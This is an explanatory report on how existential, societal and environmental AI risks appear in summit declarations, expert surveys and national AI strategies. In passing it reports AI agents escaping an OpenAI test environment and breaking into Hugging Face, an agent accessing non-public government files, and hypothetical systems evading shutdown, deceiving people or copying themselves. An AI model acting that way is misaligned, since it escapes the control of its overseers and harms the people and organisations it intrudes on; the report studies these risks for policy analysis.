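# Existential and societal risks of AI in global debate and in national AI strategies

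## What the risks are and what a national AI strategy does

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets a country's aims and priorities for artificial intelligence (AI), usually without legal force. Dozens of governments have published one, typically with chapters on computing power, data, skills and the sectors where they want AI used. Scientists, AI companies and international bodies have begun to warn that AI could escape human control, upend work and politics, and strain supplies of energy and water. Whether the strategies address these dangers depends a good deal on how one defines "risk", "strategy" and "address".

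### Four kinds of risk

Writers on AI often use one word for several problems. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents. They give the example of "privacy", which may refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. They sorted the risks into 24 types and found that the earlier classifications covered only 8 of them on average. A government could therefore follow a respected list and still miss most types of risk.

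Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An example would be AI systems more capable than people taking over the important decisions, resisting every attempt at correction, and never giving back control. Catastrophic risk is the broader risk of harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity could recover, such as a pandemic from a pathogen that terrorists designed with an AI model's help. The Black Death was catastrophic but not existential, because humanity recovered. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts its toll at 200 million people, the equivalent of four billion today.

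The same paper describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours the system had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Someone would still have to make and spread them, so the experiment is evidence about only one early step towards a catastrophe.

Societal risk is harm to institutions or to large groups, such as mass job loss, concentration of power or erosion of democratic accountability. Suppose that firms automate most routine office work within a few years, faster than the people who did it can retrain. A whole class of workers loses its income, even though no single firm has done anything unusual. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 academic documents on large-scale harms and concluded that such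 harms rarely have one source and tend to build up gradually. One of their examples is fake online content, which can lower trust in all content without directly injuring any one person. Societal risks are therefore hard to address through a legal system that acts only after a victim complains.

Socio-ecological risk is harm from AI's use of energy, water, land and minerals, together with the effects on people who live with that use. For example, a data centre in a dry district might cool its servers from the aquifer that surrounding farms depend on, until the farmers have to pay for deeper wells. Slattery and colleagues and Uuk and colleagues both have a category for environmental harm, which they describe in terms of energy consumption, materials, carbon and pollution. The term "socio-ecological" adds the effects on people, such as the farmers in this example.

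These categories overlap, most plainly in the case of concentration of power. If one company came to supply the AI that a country's ministries, banks and newspapers all run on, and began to dictate terms to them, that would be a societal risk, because a court could break the company up or a later government could pay for an alternative. People could never undo the rule of a group that used AI surveillance and censorship to stop every opposition before it formed, across the world and without end. Hendrycks and colleagues count such a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe even though humanity survives it. A promise to strengthen competition law would help with the first case but do very little about the second, so readers need to check which kind of "concentration of power" a strategy means before classifying the risk as societal or existential.

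Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. It also cuts across the categories, because it describes how harm comes about rather than how large the harm is. An AI system that deletes one firm's files and continues after being ordered to stop has escaped control, though the harm is small. The same failure in the systems that run a power grid could be catastrophic, and one that people could never reverse would be existential.

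In the European Union's AI Act of 2024, "systemic risk" refers to large-scale effects that stem from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models. In finance, the phrase usually means the collapse of a whole system through linked failures. Uuk and colleagues adopt the Act's definition and list 13 categories of systemic risk, including control, democracy, the economy, the environment and irreversible change. Because the term is so broad, a government that promises to "address systemic risks" tells its readers little unless it gives examples.

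### What a strategy is and whom it binds

A task force or a ministry usually drafts the strategy. *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, 2025), a World Bank handbook for officials that draws on more than 30 national strategies, divides the work into seven stages. A team sets itself up and maps the country's starting position, partly through interviews and workshops with outside groups. It then agrees on a vision, picks priority sectors, chooses actions, prepares to carry them out, and launches the strategy. The handbook allows that some countries may not need a strategy. It introduces the risks of AI with the examples of data privacy breaches, biased algorithms and the displacement of workers. A team that started from those examples would have one societal risk on its list but would need another source for loss of control.

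Who produces a national AI strategy varies by country. In the United States, the White House issued the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and in India, NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, wrote the 2018 strategy.

Ministers can use a national AI strategy to assign tasks to departments, set targets, commit money and announce laws they intend to propose. The strategy cannot itself place a duty on a private company or give a citizen a right to take to court. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) makes this point by comparing policy instruments in seven countries and the European Union.

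A law can create duties for people outside government. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, does so for makers and users of certain systems, and defines one class of these systems partly by a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. But a law may provide only weak enforcement. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government request information, issue guidance and publicly disclose noncompliance, but it contains no fines for companies.

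An executive order is an instruction from a head of government to the agencies below. It can take effect at once and be revoked just as quickly. President Biden's successor revoked his main order on AI safety, number 14110, in January 2025. Voluntary guidance, such as the risk management framework maintained by the US standards agency NIST, may explain good practice in more detail than any statute, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it. A safety institute, by contrast, is an organization with staff and equipment. The British government gave its AI Security Institute the job of studying and testing advanced systems. Such an institute can find that a model is dangerous, but whether anyone must act on the finding depends on powers granted elsewhere.

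Lack of money also limits what national strategies can do. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) assessed 195 governments for the 2025 edition of an index by the consultancy Oxford Insights. They report that national strategies increasingly show long-term direction, but that dedicated funding is still missing in many places.

The usual reference for which countries have a national AI strategy is the AI Index, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). Its *Policy and Governance* chapter (2026) maps adoption by year. More than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies. Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica are among the newer entrants, and Mexico and South Africa are drafting strategies, though many African countries still have none. In the European Union, 24 of the 27 member states have one,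 according to the European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*. Adding the seven newer entrants, China, India, Singapore, Thailand and the United Kingdom brings the total to at least 36 countries. Stanford HAI warns that its data cover only what governments have published, so they show intent and don't measure how well the plans have been carried out.

National AI laws are more recent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Japan, South Korea and Italy as having passed one in 2025.

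### Four levels of coverage

A simple scale for comparing how far documents deal with a given risk has four levels: silence (0), mention (1), specific provisions (2), and provisions with enforcement (3). The four sentences below come from an imaginary country whose government has to decide what to do about loss of control.

- **Level 0, silence.** "By 2030 we will train 20,000 AI specialists and open a national computing centre." Nothing else in the document touches on the risk.
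- **Level 1, mention.** "We recognise that advanced AI systems may one day act in ways that people cannot control, and we will follow international discussion of this question closely."
- **Level 2, specific provisions.** "By next June the Ministry of Science will set up a team of 30 to test the most capable models for the ability to evade shutdown, and will invite developers to submit models before release."
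- **Level 3, provisions with enforcement.** "No developer may release a model above the threshold until it has passed the shutdown test; the regulator may inspect premises, halt a release and fine an offender up to 5 per cent of turnover."

A minister could comply fully with the level 1 sentence by doing nothing, because it names no official, sets no date and describes no action that an outsider could later check. The level 2 sentence specifies a ministry, a deadline and a headcount, so a journalist can ask the following July whether the team exists. A developer may still decline the invitation at level 2, and refusal has consequences only at level 3. Prabhakar and colleagues make the same distinction when they turn general worries into questions that can be answered from a policy's text: what testing does the policy require, who is responsible for it, and must anyone report incidents?

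Assessors using the scale can overrate or underrate a strategy if they rely on its wording, since a government may cover loss of control without using the phrase. For example, a rule that a named operator must be able to shut down any automated system in a power station should get credit, at least within power stations. A score of zero is only as reliable as the search behind it. If the relevant annex is in a language the assessor cannot read, the entry should be "unknown", which Prabhakar and colleagues record separately from absence.

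The scale is also crude. With only four levels, it gives a careful testing programme and a hasty one the same score of 2. Prabhakar and colleagues use five levels and judge legal force separately from detail, because a thorough code may be voluntary and a statute may be vague. The four-level scale is adequate for checking whether governments have done anything specific, but it would be a poor basis for ranking those that have.

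### One document or the whole of policy

A strategy could include the level 3 sentence, but it would only be an announcement until parliament passed it into law. Developers would have no duty to test before then. So a strategy by itself can rarely go beyond level 2, however serious its drafters are.

The question "does this country's AI strategy deal with the risk?" can therefore be read in two ways. The narrow reading covers only the strategy document, while the wide reading covers all national AI policy, including laws, executive orders, safety institutes, security plans and official statements. If the imaginary government puts the first of the four sentences in its strategy and parliament enacts the last, the country scores 0 on the narrow reading and 3 on the wide one. While the strategy is in force, the wide score cannot be lower than the narrow one, because the wide reading includes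 the strategy.

In January 2025 the British government published an action plan mainly about computing power, data, talent and the state's own use of AI. A month later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it on serious security risks. Reading only the plan therefore gives a different picture of British policy than looking at the institute as well.

Prabhakar and colleagues argue for the wide reading, which compares a "portfolio" of each country's official instruments, because comparing only the best-known documents can hide strengths as well as gaps. To prevent assessors from adding a more favourable document after a weak result, they require them to fix the list and a cutoff date before scoring begins. The date matters because Executive Order 14110 is in an American portfolio from December 2024 but not in one from February 2025. China's portfolio is hard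 to delimit because the country has no single AI law and its AI duties are scattered across rules on content, data and cybersecurity.

The narrow reading is still worth keeping because a strategy sets out a government's aims for AI side by side and shows which ones it cares about most. Ministries will probably give less money and staff to a risk that the strategy leaves out. In a country with no AI law or institute, the strategy may also be almost the only document available to study. Both readings cover only what governments have put on paper, so neither shows whether a policy works.

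For any country, three questions follow. The first is what the government wrote about these risks in the strategy itself, and at which level. The second is what its other instruments add, and the third is how officials frame and rank the risks. Framing is the way a document defines a problem, which determines what counts as a solution and who is responsible. If officials treat loss of control as an engineering fault, the solution is a technical standard and a standards body is responsible. If they treat it as a threat to national security, an intelligence agency may test models in secret. If they regard it as speculation about the distant future, a university gets a research grant. Ranking shows in the order of chapters, in budgets and in deadlines. Two governments could include the same sentence about loss of control in their strategies but rank the risk differently, if one attaches a budget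 line and the other puts the sentence on the last page under "emerging issues".

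## How the risks are presented in international debate

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed. The launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, adds Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and executives from Microsoft and Google, and notes the absence of Meta. At the time, Meta employed Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers to dismiss the danger of extinction.

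The organisers wanted to make AI's most severe risks easier to discuss. They wrote in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about these risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The launch post mentions the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can hold in public without seeming eccentric.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 Statement on AI Risk is only 22 words long, and people who disagreed about much else could sign it. It gives no probability, date, mechanism or remedy. Signatories might fear different things, such as an engineered pathogen or a machine that nobody can switch off, and want different responses, such as a treaty or a research budget. A government that endorsed the statement would still have to decide what to do. The statement refers to "societal-scale risks" but does not mention job loss or the erosion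 of democracy. Its examples of such risks, pandemics and nuclear war, are usually classed as catastrophic risks.

### Four summits

Governments took up the subject within six months, in milder words. At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed in November 2023 that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) attributes the danger to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control". The governments were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They accepted much of the researchers' account of how things might go wrong but stopped short of the worst outcome, and the declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". The signatories included China, the United States, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

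Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union described loss of control more exactly in Seoul in May 2024. Their statement, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), covers models that might get round their safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt themselves without permission. The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model would pose severe risks if developers took no precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Outsiders could check whether those proposals appeared, as with a level 2 provision in a national strategy, but governments faced no penalty for doing nothing. China signed neither this statement nor the shorter declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the European Union.

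The emphasis changed in Paris in February 2025. The full title of the summit's statement, given in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), includes the words "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". According to ANI, an Indian news agency, the summit called for urgent action on inequality and for help for developing countries to build their own capacity. Fifty-eight countries signed, together with the European Union and the African Union. The United States, home of most frontier AI companies, and the United Kingdom, host of the first summit, refused to sign.

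A note at the top of the Paris statement limits it to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits. Governments therefore left their own military programmes out of all three meetings, although they discussed terrorists and other non-state groups that might seek chemical or biological weapons.

The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced a declaration with seven pillars, which Greater Kashmir lists:

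- wider access to AI resources
- growth that also benefits society
- security and trust
- the use of AI in scientific research
- social empowerment through access to AI
- skills and training
- resilience, efficiency and innovation in AI systems

Only the third is plainly about danger. The United States, China and the United Kingdom all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as Bhavsar (2026) reports in *AI Impact Summit 2026*. The first count of endorsers was 88 countries and international organisations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the European Union, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. The declaration is non-binding, and the summit week was "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes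 with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

This sequence may reflect the change in membership as well as governments losing interest in catastrophe. Many of the governments that joined later have no frontier AI company to regulate, and Fortune reports that many people came to New Delhi hoping to stop the benefits of AI from being concentrated in a few American and Chinese firms. For these governments, dependence on foreign suppliers may be a more immediate problem than a model that evades shutdown in a laboratory abroad.

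The scientific work on loss of control also appeared in a separate report. The ministers in Seoul took note of an interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI and looked forward to a final version before the Paris summit. This became the International AI Safety Report, with Bengio as first author of the 2025 and 2026 editions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that it covers threats from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control. The report can inform government policy but imposes no obligations.

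### Inequality, work and the environment

The declarations covered societal risks from the start. At Bletchley, governments addressed bias, privacy, accountability and deceptive content before turning to frontier models. The declarations cover jobs in less detail. The Bletchley text lists employment among the areas where AI is already used and poses risks, but it doesn't mention mass unemployment. In Seoul, ministers wanted workers to retrain as "confident users and developers of AI to enhance innovation and productivity", but that paragraph offers no income support for people who lose their jobs.

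The Paris and New Delhi summits gave prominence to inequality between countries. Governments there mostly framed the problem as exclusion, with some people and nations having AI and others going without. The remedy for exclusion is wider access to computing power, models and skills. The risk of losing control of AI suggests other remedies, such as testing a model before release or delaying its release. A government can pursue both approaches, but they may conflict when anyone can download the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that make it work). Releasing the weights spreads the benefits, but the model cannot then be recalled.

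The United Nations has promoted both the developmental view and the warnings. The leaders in Seoul welcomed a General Assembly resolution, adopted by consensus, on "seizing the opportunities" of safe AI for sustainable development. Secretary-General António Guterres has long pressed for global governance of AI. In 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel, and Bengio, who signed the extinction statement, is one of its co-chairs. Some people who warn of existential risk therefore work with the institutions that promote development.

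Environmental harm entered the declarations after Bletchley. The Bletchley text mentions clean energy, biodiversity and climate only as fields in which AI could help. Six months later, the ministers in Seoul encouraged developers to consider their "potential environmental footprint such as energy and resource consumption", and encouraged companies to use low-power chips and environmentally friendly data centres. "Encourage" is level 1 language. The Paris text has sustainability in its title, and the New Delhi text includes energy efficiency in one of its pillars.

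Focusing on efficiency makes the environmental problem an engineering one. A more efficient chip uses less energy per calculation, but total consumption still rises if the number of calculations grows faster than efficiency improves. Such a chip also does little for a village that shares an aquifer with a data centre. Neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul text mentions people who live near AI infrastructure, so both cover only the ecological part of socio-ecological risk.

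### The Security Council in 2023 and 2026

The UN Security Council first met on AI in July 2023, between the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members they could not rely on a handful of companies to guarantee the safety of systems that nobody yet understood (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*). He asked for better ways to test models for dangerous capabilities, misuse and flaws. China's representative said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, chaired another meeting on AI in 2024.

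When France convened a briefing during the General Assembly on 23 September 2026, speakers could point to actual incidents. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the Council that his staff had fought back with the help of a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. On the same day, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and accessed non-public files. Both accounts come from The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

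These incidents are better evidence for loss of control than any thought experiment, because the agents left the environment their developers meant to keep them in. They are weaker evidence for extinction risk. Hugging Face managed to defend itself, so the loss of control was only partial.

At the briefing, Amodei named misuse and loss of control as the two main risks and said that AI, if badly managed, could endanger humanity as a whole. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports his three proposals. The Council could seek narrow agreements that every country might accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. It could help build evaluation methods that keep up with the technology, and it could set global standards for testing models. The second and third proposals resemble what his colleague Clark had requested three years earlier.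 Amodei also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe, but argued that no single company could manage the risks.

Bengio went further than the executives and wanted governments to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice, calling the race "the product of choices" by the companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. If Bengio is right, a national strategy that promises to win the race adds to the danger. But a country that slows down alone may only change who develops the most advanced AI first, if competition does leave the companies no choice.

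Altman was more equivocal. He said that AI systems could concentrate power in too few hands or make decisions that people no longer understand, but he also complained that some AI developers' remarks sounded like bad science fiction. Delangue objected to "fear-based narratives" altogether. In his view, the biggest danger was unequal access to powerful AI between attackers and defenders, between a few companies and everyone else, and between countries, so he defended open-source models. He had just described an attack by runaway agents on his own company, which suggests that he disagreed with Amodei mainly about which danger comes first.

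Governments disagreed mostly about remedies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted countries to share good practice and build up their own expertise, and he opposed a global regulatory scheme. President Trump had rejected any "globalist" control of AI the day before. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation and for equal attention to development and security. Although the American government opposed international rules, it accepted that some AI incidents threaten national security. Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports that Washington and Beijing were discussing a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents.

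The warnings had reached a more powerful audience than in 2023, but some of the people giving them were the same. Altman, Amodei and Bengio had all signed the extinction statement. Their repeated appearances show that influential people are spreading the message, but give little indication of how many other experts agree.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, surveyed a much larger group using a Delphi study. In this method, experts answer the same questions several times, and between rounds they see the group's ratings and reasons but not who gave which answer. Between September and November 2025, 272 people from 37 countries took part, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The questions covered the 24 types of risk that Slattery and colleagues had distilled from earlier lists.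 Participants rated the likely harm only for types they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each type, every expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the following five years. "Substantial" harm meant, for example, up to 99 deaths, and "severe" harm up to a million. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or damage to civilisation on a similar scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. If an expert gave 5 points to negligible harm, 15 to minor, 30 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic, her estimated chance of catastrophe was 20 per cent and her average severity was 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The team then averaged these figures across the experts.

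Participants did this once on the assumption that governments and firms carried on as before, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Without new efforts, 18 of the 24 types had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The five with the highest average severity were these:

| Type of risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new efforts (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
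|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

The first and third rows overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only people using AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" also includes accidents and systems that pursue the wrong goals. The order of the rows means little because the severity scores differ by at most 0.05.

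Pragmatic efforts lowered every estimate. For AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, the chance of catastrophe fell from about 17 to 9 per cent. Five types of risk stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Three of those five are societal or environmental. The participants' comments suggest that these three stayed high because data centres would go on consuming energy and the companies building AI were well placed to keep the gains, neither of which a safety test on a model would change.

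These figures cover more than the risk of human extinction. The top category includes an "existential threat to humanity", but a loss of $100 billion also qualifies. The team raised that threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion every year. Even with mitigation, the estimated chance of catastrophe from environmental harm was still 12 per cent. On the environmental scale alone, a catastrophe would mean devastation across a continent within five years, but some of the 34 raters may have had financial losses in mind instead. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have concentrated on one form of harm. The team did not ask how likely it is that at least one catastrophe happens, and adding up the 18 results does not give that probability.

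The choice of participants probably raised the estimates. Some nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues. Of the 826 experts in the recruitment channels that the team could track, 163 took part. Among the 211 participants who gave a region, 167 came from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and two from Africa. The panel's priorities are therefore a poor guide to those of experts in Latin America or Africa. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, though for much larger disasters, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one case.

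In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, without a time limit. Among the 1,321 who answered, the median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent among audience members who answered a similar question before a public event at Harvard. The wording differed a little and the event took place two years later, but much of the difference probably reflects who chooses to attend a talk on AI and extinction.

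Some members of the Delphi panel were also sceptical. One wrote that no existing AI tool was advanced enough to form its own goals, and another thought that any harm would come from human values in the model. The experts agreed more on who should act. For nearly every type of risk, they gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the wider public to be the most exposed.

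### How prominent each risk is

The number of meetings on AI is a rough measure of the subject's prominence. The Security Council, the UN's highest body on security, has met on it several times since July 2023. However, these meetings do not all show concern about extinction, since the American warning in 2023 was about censorship and repression. The number of signatures on declarations is also an imperfect measure of concern. It rose from 29 at Bletchley to about 90 in New Delhi, but this may be as much because the text required little of signatories as because concern had grown.

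The wording of the declarations is more informative because governments negotiate it. "Catastrophic" appears once in the Bletchley text and nowhere in the Seoul documents, where ministers used "severe" eight times. Yet the Seoul ministers described loss of control in more detail than the Bletchley text had, so counting alarming words would give a misleading measure of concern.

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues provides the most direct measure, though it covers only specialists. Its 272 participants could each choose up to three of the 24 risk types as their greatest concerns for the next five years. If everyone had picked three at random, about 12.5 per cent of participants would have chosen each type. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation (23.5), disinformation and influence (22.1), and then dangerous capabilities and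 the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6 each). Three of these five are societal risks. Neither environmental harm nor AI systems pursuing their own goals made the top five.

The claim that existential, societal and environmental risks are all prominent therefore needs some qualification. Leading scientists and AI companies have publicly discussed extinction since May 2023. Governments at the early summits accepted that catastrophe and loss of control were possible but did not use the word "extinction", and later declarations gave more space to growth and access. Concern about societal risks is the most widely shared, from the UN and developing countries to many AI specialists, although the declarations give less attention to mass unemployment than to bias or unequal access. Summit texts have covered AI's environmental impact since 2024, mostly as a matter of efficiency. The subject has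 received less attention in security debates. For example, dpa-AFX's account of the September 2026 briefing includes warnings about bioweapons, runaway systems and concentrated power, but nothing on energy or water.

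## What studies of many countries' documents have found

More than 80 countries released official AI strategies between 2017 and mid-2025, according to Radu's *Charting the AI Landscape* (2026). The figures from Stanford and the European Commission established only a minimum of 36. Few people can read 80 strategies closely, let alone the related laws and orders, so researchers who compare many countries limit how much they read or how closely they read it. Some use a language model to process the documents, others score a short list of documents or count keywords, and a few study a handful of texts in depth. The choice of method strongly affects which risks appear neglected.

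### A language model and 1,000 documents

The largest comparison is a joint project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It uses AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which a language model classified more than 950 of these documents. By April 2026 the team had covered more than 1,000 (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

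The model rated how well each document covers each of the 24 types of risk that the experts in the Delphi study assessed. It chose from three scores: no coverage, minimal coverage (a brief mention without specific measures) and good coverage (explicit measures, usually described in at least a paragraph). Minimal coverage corresponds roughly to level 1 on the four-level scale. Good coverage combines levels 2 and 3 because the rubric does not separate enforceable measures from voluntary ones.

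CSET reports that the team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents are enough to rule out a poor model, but they give little evidence of how well a good one recognises rare risks. For example, about 5.6 per cent of the American federal documents in the archive mention environmental harm, so a random sample of six would have a 71 per cent chance of including none that do.

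The most covered risks were security vulnerabilities in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered were these:

- AI welfare and rights, meaning the possible interests of AI systems themselves
- multi-agent risks, which come from AI systems interacting with one another
- the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort
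- power centralisation
- environmental harm

"Governance failure" should not be counted among the well-covered risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* notes that the category's high ranking is not usable because the model did not interpret the category well enough. The category refers to rules and institutions that fail to keep up with AI, and a document should count only if it describes how they might fail. Nearly every document in the archive describes governance of some kind, so the category is easy to misapply.

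Most of the documents in the archive are American, federal and in English, and many are only proposals, so the MIT AI Risk Initiative advises against treating the results as representative of the world. The team also found that the model tends to classify a document as covering a risk when the text only uses governance language. A systematic validation study was still under way when the team published results from a March 2026 snapshot.

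Some members of the team later turned the American bias into an advantage by studying only American documents. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, took 684 federal documents from between January 2020 and 20 January 2026 and published counts for every risk. The following table gives 15 of the 24:

| Type of risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with good coverage |
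|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 23.8% | 72 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 130 | 19.0% | 50 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 16.4% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
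| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 |
| Inequality and worse employment | 36 | 5.3% | 7 |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3.1% | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals each appear in 38 documents, but ten documents set out specific measures for such systems and only two for environmental harm. No type of risk received good coverage in more than half of the documents that mention it. Some of these numbers are so small that a few misclassified bills could change the order of the risks, and Hung and colleagues advise caution with the results for the rarest ones.

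The counts probably make environmental harm and job loss look more neglected than they are, because CSET usually leaves general laws out of AGORA, even if they apply to AI. For example, a data centre that draws on an aquifer may need a permit under a water law that never mentions AI, and a dismissed office worker may have rights under employment law. General law offers much less protection against an AI system that resists correction, so leaving it out matters less for loss of control. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that a risk with little coverage in AI documents may still be adequately regulated.

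The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that documents in the full archive mention risks most often in connection with deploying AI systems and monitoring them in use. Rules that begin at deployment would have done little about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, since those agents escaped during a test.

### Twenty-one instruments and 29 risks

A smaller exercise used a scale almost identical to the four coverage levels. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 governance instruments on 29 risks. That makes 609 scores, with an average of 0.64 out of 3, which is below the score for a bare mention. Franklin grouped the risks into eight domains:

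| Domain | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 |
| Governance and institutional | 0.85 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 |
| Long-term and existential | 0.67 |
| Information and epistemic | 0.62 |
| Operational and infrastructure | 0.48 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 |

These eight figures average 0.63, which is consistent with the overall average of 0.64 because the domains may contain different numbers of risks.

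Franklin's other headline figures are harder to reconcile with it. They concern 168 pairs of an instrument and a domain (21 times 8). In 58 per cent of the pairs the instrument is silent, in 30 per cent it mentions the risk, in 10 per cent it has provisions, and in 2 per cent it has provisions with enforcement. These shares imply an average of

0 × 0.58 + 1 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.56.

Rounding in the published percentages could raise that to 0.58 at most. Franklin does not explain the difference, but part of it probably comes from the move from single risks to whole domains. If an instrument mentions only one of the four risks in a domain, its average for that domain is 0.25, which becomes 0 if every pair must have a whole-number score. Low averages are common in this sample, so rounding to whole numbers would remove more than it adds.

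This cannot be the full explanation, because Franklin gives 2.3 as the highest domain score of any instrument. That would round to 2, so no pair should have reached level 3. The 0.64 figure is more reliable because it agrees with the domain averages. The 2 per cent amounts to only three or four pairs, so it is better read as a sign that enforcement is rare than as a measurement. Averaging can also hide enforcement, since an instrument with one fully enforced rule in a domain of four risks would score only 0.75.

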